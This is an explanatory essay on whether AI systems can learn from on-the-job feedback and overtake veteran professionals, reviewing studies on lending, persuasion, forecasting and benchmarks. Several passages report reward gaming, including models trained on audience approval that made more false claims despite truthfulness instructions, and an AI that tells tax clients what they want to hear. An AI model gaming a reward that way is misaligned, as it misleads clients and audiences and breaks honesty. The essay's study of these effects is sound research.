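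Old records are especially useful when the task is prediction. A hurricane follows the same path whatever the forecast was, so researchers can use a storm from 1990 to test a method invented in 2026. In much professional work, though, the decision changes the result, so a tax firm's old files can't show how a different choice would have turned out.

Most occupations include both kinds of work. With enough past tax returns to learn from, an AI might predict better than an adviser with forty years of experience which ones the tax authority will question. The successes in weather forecasting make that plausible, but they give much less reason to expect an AI to be better at planning the sale of a family business, where there are fewer comparable cases and the adviser's choices affect what happens.

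Even an AI that overtook the adviser might have learned everything it knew from old returns before the firm installed it. Cursor's models are the clearest example here of AI that improves through use, but their gains were measured against their own earlier versions.

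## Which professional skills give too little feedback to learn from?

In his June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel asks why AI has improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at programming. Both are easy to check, by whether the right item arrived from Etsy or whether the program passes its tests. Part of his answer is that a task also has to be repeatable, or "grindable" as he puts it, before today's models can become good at it. Much professional work isn't repeatable. For example, nobody can try the same lawsuit twice.

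### Checkable but not repeatable

To train a model to program, a developer can make a thousand identical copies of some software with a missing feature and set an agent to work on each. Some agents succeed and others fail, and because they all started from the same place, the training can pick out what the successful ones did differently. The developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would block them. The developer can build imitation websites instead. That takes a lot of work now, but Patel expects AI to take over the work, and models to get better at using computers quickly once it does.

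He sees no similar solution for winning elections or court cases, building a company or trading profitably. Each attempt happens in the real world, and the result may take months or years. If a candidate loses, her adviser can't rerun the campaign to find out whether a different speech would have won.

Current models need this much repetition only because they learn so little from each attempt. A learner as efficient as a person might need just a few elections, so Patel's argument describes a limit of today's methods, not a permanent one. It also applies mainly to choosing actions, since an AI can learn to predict results from old records, as the hurricane models did.

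Developers can sometimes simulate the people involved. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor find it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, and they warn that any simulated user introduces errors. Still, some of what a model learns from simulated people carries over to real ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches for simulated customers, played by another language model using 20 personalities. Real people then compared pitches from one of the trained models with those from its untrained version, and preferred the trained model's 56% of the time. These people only said which pitch made them more likely to buy, and a juror who has sat through a three-week trial is probably harder to simulate than a shopper reading a product description.

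### Rare events

Suppose that one patient in 10,000 dies of a reaction to a standard anaesthetic technique, and that a new technique would halve the risk. An anaesthetist who treats 500 patients a year treats 20,000 in forty years. She can expect two of these deaths if she always uses the old technique and one if she always uses the new one, so her own results can't tell her which is better. By the usual statistical standards, the number of patients needed for each technique is roughly:

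patients = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks of death with the two techniques. The answer is about 470,000 patients for each technique, or 47 careers' worth for both together. A fleet of AI anaesthetists could treat that many, but about 24 more patients would die in the group that got the old technique.

Simulators let people and machines practise for emergencies they will rarely or never meet. An AI could rehearse its response to the reaction thousands of times, if doctors understand how the reaction develops. But the simulator can't show which technique causes fewer reactions unless its designers already know.

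### Several causes at once

A lawyer wins a case after giving a good closing speech, but she also had a convincing witness, a sympathetic judge and a badly prepared opponent. She can't tell from the verdict how much the speech helped, and her next case will have a different witness, judge, opponent and speech.

The same problem arises within a single long task. Cursor gives the example of an agent that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, recovers, and then makes hundreds of valid tool calls. The mistake barely affects the final reward, so the model learns little from it. When training Composer 2.5, a later version of its programming agent, Cursor inserted a written hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools. It then trained the model to act at that step as it would have with the hint. This resembles the self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues, but it targets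 one mistake.

An expert could criticise a lawyer's trial in the same way, if the expert knew which step was wrong. But two experienced barristers may disagree about whether calling a particular witness was a mistake, whereas Cursor can be certain that a tool doesn't exist. A model trained on the barristers' criticism would learn their errors too. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that an AI's mistakes are harder to predict than a student's. People learning calculus tend to misunderstand it in the same few ways, so a teacher can prepare for them, but it is harder to design training that catches all of an AI's mistakes.

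A large number of cases makes it easier to separate the causes of an outcome. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward from real users as noisy, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions for each model update. A law firm with forty trials a year has far less data to learn from.

Researchers can also try to separate causes using old records. If doctors give a new drug mostly to healthier patients, the drug will look better than it is, so researchers compare patients who were similar before treatment. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked how well this works in 106 cases where researchers had used patient data to imitate a particular randomised trial. The estimated effects correlated with the trials' results at 0.58, and at 0.83 in the 62 cases that copied the trial's design most closely.

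That is good enough to make records useful, but nearly all of these comparisons concerned drugs. Wang, Tang and colleagues left out behavioural, financial and educational interventions because they are complex, dependent on context and hard to standardise. Professional advice has the same features. For example, a file may show that two businesses had similar profits but not that one owner was barely speaking to his brother.

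### The applicants a bank turns away

A bank finds out whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it lends the money. In *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) show how this can trap a system that learns from its own decisions. They assume the bank gains one unit when a borrower repays, loses one when a borrower defaults, and gets nothing if it refuses the loan. It should therefore lend whenever the chance of repayment is above 50%.

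Suppose that a very simple model estimates this chance with a single weight, w:

chance of repayment = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w × x))

For a salaried applicant x is 1, and for a self-employed applicant it is −1. 90% of salaried and 80% of self-employed applicants would repay, so the bank should lend to both. But a few early loans to self-employed people went badly, and w starts at 0.4, so the bank lends only to salaried applicants. It makes 1,000 loans, 900 borrowers repay, and training raises w to 2.2 to match that repayment rate.

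| | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate at the start | 60% | 40% |
| Model's estimate after 1,000 loans, all to salaried applicants | 90% | 10% |
| True share who would repay | 90% | 80% |

The model now predicts with much more confidence that self-employed people won't repay, although the bank has lent to none since the early loans. The bank's records look excellent because 90% of borrowers repaid, exactly as the model now predicts. But each loan to a self-employed applicant would have earned 0.6 units on average (0.8 minus 0.2). If 500 apply each year, the bank misses out on 300 units annually.

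The false confidence comes partly from using one weight for both groups. With separate weights, the estimate for self-employed people would have stayed at 40%, which is less extreme, but the bank would still have refused them all. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a similar formal example, in which training only on accepted cases pushes a model's only parameter to its maximum.

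The simplest remedy is to lend to a random sample of refused applicants. If the bank did this with 20 self-employed people, about 16 would repay and the bank would soon see the error. But if the model had been right about them, the bank would have lost about 16 units. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes lending to a random sample of applicants as very costly for this reason.

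Pacchiano and colleagues try to choose more carefully which applicants to lend to. Their method temporarily adds a new applicant to the training data as if that person had repaid, retrains the model, and approves the loan if the retrained model predicts repayment. Among applicants the ordinary model would refuse, it was three to five times as likely to approve those who should get a loan as those who shouldn't. When a wrongly approved borrower defaults, the model gets data that corrects the mistake, which never happens after a wrong refusal. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) also suggests recourse, which gives refused applicants a way to change the decision and so adds more of them to the data.

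Any such experiment has to pay for itself. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a simplified version in which applicants are indistinguishable, and finds that the lender's problem is deciding when to stop lending. A lender can therefore follow the best available policy and still stop before it discovers that it was wrong.

Banks can avoid some of the cost by using their existing records. They can guess whether refused applicants would have repaid, but *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir, 2024) found that this has only modest potential to improve lending models. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses differences between loan officers. If the bank assigns applications to officers at random, a lenient officer will approve some people whom a strict one would have refused, and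 their repayment records show whether the strict officer would have been right. This gives no information about people whom every officer would refuse.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists many other fields with the same gap, including medical testing, hiring, child welfare and financial auditing. A tax authority learns that a return was wrong only by inspecting it, so the tax firm's score, the percentage of returns accepted without correction, will include some wrong returns that nobody inspected. An AI that learned from that score might conclude that a doubtful deduction was safe. Inspecting some returns at random would help, as would granting some loans at random, but a child welfare agency can't leave children in dangerous homes to improve its data.

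### Rules and markets that change

Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the chance of repayment for a given kind of applicant stays the same over time. A recession changes that chance, so the bank's earlier evidence about self-employed borrowers may become misleading.

The usual remedy is to give recent results more weight, which leaves fewer results to learn from. Sometimes none are recent enough. If the tax authority takes five years to decide whether a trust is acceptable and the government rewrites the rules every four, every result concerns rules that no longer apply.

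An AI can learn what a new tax law requires by reading it on the day the government publishes it, without waiting for a rejected return, but it can't learn from the text how strictly inspectors will enforce the law. Financial markets are even harder to learn from, because traders who exploit a pattern in prices tend to make it disappear. A hundred thousand copies of an AI trading on the same pattern would erase it much faster than one veteran would.

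### Rewards that a learner can game

When the real result is slow or hard to see, a developer can reward something easier to measure. For example, a tax firm could train a reward model on clients' ratings and use it to score every piece of advice immediately. But the AI might then learn to tell clients what they want to hear, and leave them with penalties years later.

El and Zou found this kind of trade-off when they trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The table shows results for models trained on both the audience's choices and their stated reasons. False claims here are misleading product descriptions in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

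| Model and task | Contests won against its untrained version | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Another AI model identified the false claims, and human evaluators checked its accuracy. Some of the increases were small, and Llama's social media posts became more truthful, so training on approval doesn't always make a model less honest. But nothing in the reward discouraged false claims that the audience liked.

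Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulation, because users complain when their work doesn't get done. They treat each case of cheating as a bug report and correct the reward. This method works for faults that users notice. But a client who is happy with bad tax advice won't report it until the penalty arrives, and a reward model trained on feedback from happy clients will have learned to score that advice highly.

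### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

An AI might not need feedback on lawsuits if it could learn general skills from tasks that do give feedback. Patel describes this as the main bet of the AI companies, which train models on huge numbers of checkable tasks in the hope of producing an agent that can make plans, recover from mistakes and learn a new job while doing it. He calls it an open question whether this will work, but writes that if it did, an AI given $100 million in 2002 could have built SpaceX.

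Skills do transfer between similar kinds of checkable work. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model, on 1,700 tasks improved its scores on all six outside benchmarks tested, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. One of these benchmarks requires building software over several hours, which none of the training tasks did. The model completed five of its 20 tasks, up from one before training. Patel suspects that training on short tasks doesn't prepare models for long ones, and this result is some evidence against him, although it rests on four extra successes.

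Transfer to other professions looks much weaker. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Models trained on maths, code or both improved by an average of 11.1 points on maths and 5.8 on code, but fell by 0.3 on legal, financial, medical and fact-checking questions. They then trained three copies of one small model on different subjects, and the maths and code versions again got worse at those questions. Training on professional questions didn't reliably help with other professional questions either. A model trained on finance did worse on tests of medicine and law.

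These models had at most 32 billion weights, and most had far fewer. Much larger models with more varied training might transfer more. The professional tests also had right answers, so they measured transfer to a different subject, which should be easier than transfer to work that nobody can check.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, tested open-ended conversation, which has no answer key. They trained copies of a 4-billion-weight model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies got a reward for a correct final answer, and others got a score from a reward model that had learned people's preferences. The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model.

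| Training | Maths problems solved | Open-ended answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Maths, correct answers rewarded | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Many subjects, correct answers rewarded | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Conversation, learned reward | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Practising maths improved the model's conversation, but less than half as much as training on conversation did. More practice on questions with checkable answers didn't close the gap, since a similar model trained on 46 times as many of them scored only 30.3% on conversation. But training with the learned reward improved maths almost as much as rewarding correct answers did.

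This makes learned rewards look like the better way to teach work that is hard to check, but the test favours them because a model trained to score well with one AI judge of people's preferences should also score well with another. Yin and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone who followed the model's advice was better off, so they could have missed the harm a gamed reward would cause. None of these experiments tested long professional work with real consequences, so they don't answer Patel's question.

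A reader of Patel's December 2025 essay suggests that a large group of AI agents could instead notice which skills its customers need, build practice environments for those skills and train on the results. This could work for skills that can be practised in a realistic simulation, even if transfer stays weak.

### Do veterans have the same problem?

An experienced loan officer doesn't see what happens to most of the people she refuses, and an anaesthetist doesn't work long enough to measure a very rare risk. Forty years in such a job can make people more confident without making them more accurate, as we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions for intuitive expertise.

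Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers with a case heading for trial to name the least favourable result that would count as a win and estimate their chance of achieving it. The researchers later learned the outcomes of 481 cases. The lawyers were overconfident on the whole, and the estimates of those with more years of experience matched their actual success rates no more closely than those of less experienced lawyers. Asking some of them to think of reasons they might fail didn't help.

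These lawyers did eventually learn the results of their cases, but advocates also have reasons to stay optimistic, such as attracting and keeping clients. The results could also be slow to arrive. Of the 859 lawyers at the start, 331 had their cases dropped from the study because the court postponed the trial until after the study ended. Forecasting is only part of the job, and a lawyer can get better at winning cases while remaining too optimistic about them. However, an earlier Dutch study that Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues describe found that specialised lawyers judged their chances more accurately than general practitioners did.

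In this kind of forecasting, veterans may have learned little from their results that an AI would have to match. An AI could beat them with ordinary statistics from court records, and it would have no reason to impress clients unless its developers rewarded it for doing so.

Some people do become very good at work that offers few repeats. Patel's example is Lyndon Johnson, who fought only a handful of elections of his own. Success in a few elections can owe a lot to luck, and many less lucky politicians have been forgotten. But if Johnson's skill was real, he must have learned much of it from something other than election results, such as thousands of conversations in which he could see at once whether he was persuading someone.

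People bring a lot of prior knowledge to such work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that a person can learn to operate a robot by remote control with very little training, while AI developers have to collect data from a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes. People probably have a similar head start in reading faces and tones of voice. Their advantage is much less clear in work done mainly on paper, where a model may have read more contracts and judgments than any lawyer.

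Being there in person also helps. A loan officer who visits a shop can see that the shelves are empty, and a barrister can see a juror stop listening. Courts and clients may not allow the cameras an AI would need to see these things.

Colleagues can also tell a veteran what happened with the options she didn't choose. A loan officer might hear from a friend at another bank that a man she refused got his loan there and repaid it early, which is the information the model in the loan example lacked. An AI could ask for such reports too, and a bank could arrange for it to receive them routinely. Until then, the AI depends on people being as frank with it as they are with someone they have known for twenty years.

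## How do current AI systems compare with experienced professionals?

Comparisons of general-purpose language models with working professionals give very different results depending on the work. AI beats champion debaters at changing people's minds in a text chat, and it now finishes near the top of forecasting tournaments. But in a 2026 test of freelance projects, the best model matched the professional's work on only 15.8% of them. Few of the people in any of these comparisons probably had forty years of experience in their occupation.

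### Reports, spreadsheets and slides

The broadest comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, in 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers. Each turned a piece of real work into a task, with a request, any files needed and a finished deliverable such as a report or spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the human and AI deliverables without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

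Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables across 220 tasks as good as the professional's or better. That is a little below parity, which would be a score above 50% because ties count in the AI's favour. If 10% of comparisons were ties, for example, parity would be 55%. The result is from October 2025, and scores for OpenAI's models had been rising steadily, so today's models would probably do better.

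The graders also cared about presentation. GPT-5 was especially good at following instructions and calculating correctly, but Opus 4.1, which was better at formatting and slide layout, scored higher overall. When the researchers gave GPT-5 extra instructions, mostly about checking the layout of its files, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Clients want readable reports, but a gain from better formatting doesn't show that GPT-5 has become more expert in a field such as accounting.

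A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for mistakes like giving the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. If veterans are valuable partly because they rarely make such mistakes, an AI could win most comparisons and still be a worse choice.

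The tasks came with complete instructions, and the researchers left out work that needed extensive tacit knowledge, a firm's own software or conversations with other people. An AI that won most of these comparisons would be better than experienced professionals at producing a document from complete instructions. It might still be unable to find out what the instructions should include, such as the garden centre's agreement about vouchers.

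### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 240 complete projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements and video games, and half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The freelancers the researchers recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork, or about 14 months full-time. Some may have had long careers elsewhere, but the paper doesn't report them.

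Three human evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. At launch in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. GPT-5 passed on 1.7%, although its win rate in *GDPval* was 39%. Freelance projects often involve video, sound or 3D models, which the AI systems handled badly. Some systems submitted corrupt files, and one produced eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

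Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported higher scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Part of the improvement may come from a better harness, which gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. It also included a second AI agent that criticised each attempt until it accepted one or the budget ran out. The feedback lets an AI correct its work within a project, but doesn't give it a memory of earlier clients.

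In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. A grader who looked only at the picture would have missed this.

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models. The judge's estimated pass rate for GPT-5.5 was 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the rate found by human evaluators. Its estimate for Opus 4.8 was more than double the human evaluators' figure. The center attributes these differences to AI judges not yet being able to operate professional software well enough to inspect the work.

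Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required teamwork or dealing with a client, or whose results take time to appear. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that both this test and *GDPval* are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions. Even an AI that passed on every project might not know what to do when a client changed his mind halfway through.

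### How long a task takes, and how long it takes to learn

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the length of tasks to track progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software tasks and tested AI models on the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human time, of the tasks it completes half the time. In its usual form, the calculation assumes that success falls with the logarithm of human time:

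chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

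An AI with a horizon of 80,000 hours wouldn't necessarily have the expertise of someone with a forty-year career, because the people METR timed were already experts, and their times didn't include the years they spent becoming so. An adviser with thirty years of experience might see within five minutes that the tax authority will reject a proposed trust, while a beginner might not see the problem after a month. By METR's measure, that is a five-minute task. Typing up a stack of receipts might take 16 hours, but almost anybody could do it. A horizon is also not the time an AI can work unattended, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out.

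In some kinds of work, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. AI systems succeeded about as often on the long freelance projects as on the short ones. They could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning as another example of a task that is quick for people but hard for AI. In *GDPval*, however, AI won less often on longer tasks.

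Even in software, the difficulty of a task for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that took 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. So a model can move from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

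Estimates of human time can also differ a lot. The *GDPval* paper gives a median of 5 hours for its 220 graded tasks, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) later estimated a median of 2.34 hours. Time horizons are useful for tracking progress in software, but they can't show whether an AI has overtaken a veteran in software or any other field.

### Debaters and fundraisers

Persuasion allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can measure whether people changed their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested persuasion on 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a British political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

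| Persuaders | Experience | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None required | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.9 years of competition on average | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours of training | 9.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 conversations | 6.9 |

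AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did before coaching, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had helped choose the topics, done paid research and competed for cash prizes. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, and none of the 275 people beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

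Despite their thousands of conversations, the canvassers did no better than the tournament's top amateurs. Much of their skill may depend on seeing and hearing the other person, which they couldn't do by text. The AI's win over them is therefore weak evidence that an AI could beat them on a doorstep. The participants were also strangers, so the experiments don't show how an AI would do against an adviser whom a client had trusted for twenty years.

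The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The advantage is still real, since a campaign would have no reason to impose that limit, but it doesn't suggest that the AI chose better arguments than the debaters did. The more factual claims a group or AI model made, the more it persuaded people. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, so persuading people is a poor test of whether an adviser gives good advice.

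In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after a political conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

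Only the debaters had a chance to learn between experiments. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by one point, which could be chance. The AI didn't learn from its conversations, but it benefited indirectly from experience because researchers had instructed it to use the strategy that had been most persuasive in earlier experiments.

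### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasts can be checked against what happens. Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting website, said in February that its professional forecasters were still more accurate than AI, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. AI has since caught up with strong human forecasters on other tests. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on its ForecastBench test, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

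The tournament had hundreds of entrants, so the winner probably needed some luck as well as skill. The Telling the Future article, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". But strong performances in several tournaments make a fluke less likely. Top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so some of the people the AI beat may have used it too.

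We don't know how long these forecasters had practised, but that may not matter much. Superforecasters, the best-known group, qualify through their results. A 2015 study found that they judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. The study of American lawyers suggests that long experience doesn't always make people better at prediction, so a superforecaster may be harder to beat than a typical veteran.

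AI systems can also practise forecasting in a way that people can't. Developers give a system only the information available before some past event, record its forecast, change its instructions or sources, and run it again with its memory wiped. A person who knows who won an election can't forget the result and try again. The system improves through experience, but its developers decide what to change, so this process is closer to training a new version than to learning on the job.

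AI is less well proven on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if someone made a particular decision. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how cutting police funding would affect crime. About a year earlier, AI systems had done much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts thought they were still behind the best superforecasters. Tax advisers face conditional questions all the time, such as whether a family would pay less tax if it set up a trust. Winning the Metaculus Cup every season would not show that an AI could answer such questions well.

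### Doctors

Some medical studies test whether AI helps doctors, rather than whether it can outperform them. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) is a randomised trial of this kind. As with the Swedish mammography trial, better diagnoses in such a trial wouldn't show how the AI would do alone. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) does compare AI with physicians in primary care. One of its authors co-founded Doctorina, the company behind the clinical AI system, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

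According to *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), researchers usually rely on a small panel of physicians, often from one institution or specialty, to grade an AI's written reasoning. Leading language models are a poor substitute because they often disagree with the physicians and with one another. The paper presents a model trained to grade as physicians do. Such a model would make larger studies possible, but agreement with physicians doesn't show that patients would recover more often.

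Even a study of patient outcomes would have to report the doctors' ages, because the oldest group may not be the best, as was true of the American hospitalists.

### What the comparisons leave out

The table compares the tests with the clearest information about the people and the judging.

| Test | People | Practice | Tools and local knowledge | Who or what judged | Did the AI learn during the test? |
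|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Professionals in 44 occupations | 14 years on average | Based on their own work, but without tasks needing much tacit knowledge | Others in the same occupation | No |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers | 2,341 hours on Upwork on average, full careers not reported | Their own past projects, but without contact with clients | Trained evaluators and subject experts | Only by revising work within a project |
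| Persuasion, debaters | International competitors | 8.9 years on average | Research beforehand, but only text chat with strangers | Change in listeners' opinions | No |
| Persuasion, canvassers | Staff of a fundraising firm | Median of about 10,000 conversations | A familiar charity in the donation test, but only text chat with strangers | Change in opinions, or money given | No |
| Metaculus Cup | Tournament entrants | Not reported | Their own choice of tools | Events | Not reported, though developers can improve systems on past questions |

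None of the researchers selected people for having very long careers. This may not matter much in routine work. On the invented learning curve used earlier, an adviser with 14 years' experience needs 43 minutes for a standard return, and one with forty years' experience needs 31. An AI much faster than the less experienced adviser would probably be faster than the more experienced one too.

The veteran's advantage should be larger on rare problems, but *GDPval* includes few of them. Its tasks averaged 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represented the occupation's work, so most are the kind of work that a professional with 14 years of experience has done many times. A test of problems that come up once a decade might give a very different result.

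The AI also won without learning on the job, as in outcome A of the tax example. The models that beat the debaters kept no memory from one conversation to the next, and nothing in the results suggests that the debaters would have won with another thirty years of competition. So a model that no longer learns could overtake veterans in some kinds of work before anyone builds a system that learns steadily on the job.

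But the tests provide little evidence about Yu Su's argument that expertise depends on knowing a particular workplace, because the AI didn't have to learn how one worked. In *GDPval*'s one small experiment on this, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details like where to find the relevant figures and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the missing context. The researchers didn't test whether it would have done better after a year at the same firm.

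## What study would show that an AI had overtaken veterans?

To find out whether a year at a firm can make an AI better than the firm's most experienced people, researchers have to let it work there for a year and then test it against them. They also need to test a copy of the AI that was frozen at the start, to show how much of the result is due to the year's experience. Researchers have compared AI with professionals, and AI that remembers with AI that doesn't, but none of the studies described so far made both comparisons.

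The closest design is a simulated clinic. Zhang (2026), in *MedEvoEval*, had an AI doctor see 500 simulated patients in order, then ran it on 200 new patients with its accumulated memory and again with no memory. Each consultation began with a brief complaint, and the doctor had to ask questions and order tests to learn more. After a case, a second AI model that knew the correct diagnosis could write short rules for the doctor to look up later. A formula set the score for each case:

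utility = 0.6 × quality − 0.2 × (steps ÷ 10) − 0.1 × (tests ÷ 3) − 0.1 × (share of tests that returned nothing)

Quality runs from 0 to 1 and combines the diagnosis, the evidence for it and the treatment plan. With memory, the AI doctor took 0.9 fewer steps per patient and its utility rose by 0.048. The shorter consultations account for 0.018 of that rise, so less than two-thirds could have come from better medicine. The AI doctor also kept adding to its memory during the 200 test cases, so the gain includes lessons from the test itself. A language model played the patients, another marked the work, and no human doctors took part.

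### Six groups in one occupation

Suppose a chain of tax practices runs a fuller study over two years. In the first year, the AI prepares returns in the order they arrive, gets the corrections and official letters a human adviser would get, and keeps what it learns. In the second year, the chain assigns each new return at random to one of six groups, so that senior people don't end up with the hardest clients. The people and the learning AI keep learning throughout.

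| Group | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Advisers with about 2 years in practice | Shows what beginners get wrong |
| Advisers with about 10 years | May be the best group of people |
| Advisers with about 40 years | The veterans |
| Learning AI | Keeps its notes, or changes its weights, from case to case |
| Frozen control | The same AI, wiped before each return |
| Newer frozen model | Shows whether the firm could have waited for the next release |

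The order of the cases matters because tax rules change. If the researchers shuffled the returns, the AI could learn from a June ruling and apply it to a March return.

Every group, including the frozen control, needs the same client files. Otherwise some of the measured gain may come from more data, as in the sales forecasts that Asawa and colleagues tested. In the tax study, the frozen control should lack only what the learning AI has retained. The human advisers should have worked at the chain for at least a year, or the AI might beat the veterans just because it knows where the clients keep their receipts.

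The chain must also offer something to learn. Asawa and colleagues require every series of tasks to contain a hidden pattern and leave room for improvement, so systems must start well below the maximum score. If every client followed the textbook, a learning AI and its frozen control would score the same, and the study would show very little about learning.

### Rules to settle before the first return

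The researchers should publish their main outcome measure in advance, for example the percentage of returns with an error that changes the tax bill by more than 1%. Independent inspectors would have to check every return in the study against the client's records, because the tax authority inspects only some returns. The researchers should also record how large the errors were, how long each return took and what it cost.

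The study also needs a rule for unfinished work. In the vending-machine test by Cheng and colleagues, a model called Hy3 Preview made an average profit of $1,555 but finished only one of its five simulated years. The other four ended early because it had stopped placing orders. An AI that passed difficult returns to a colleague could have a very low error rate, so the study should report those returns separately and count them as failures in the main result.

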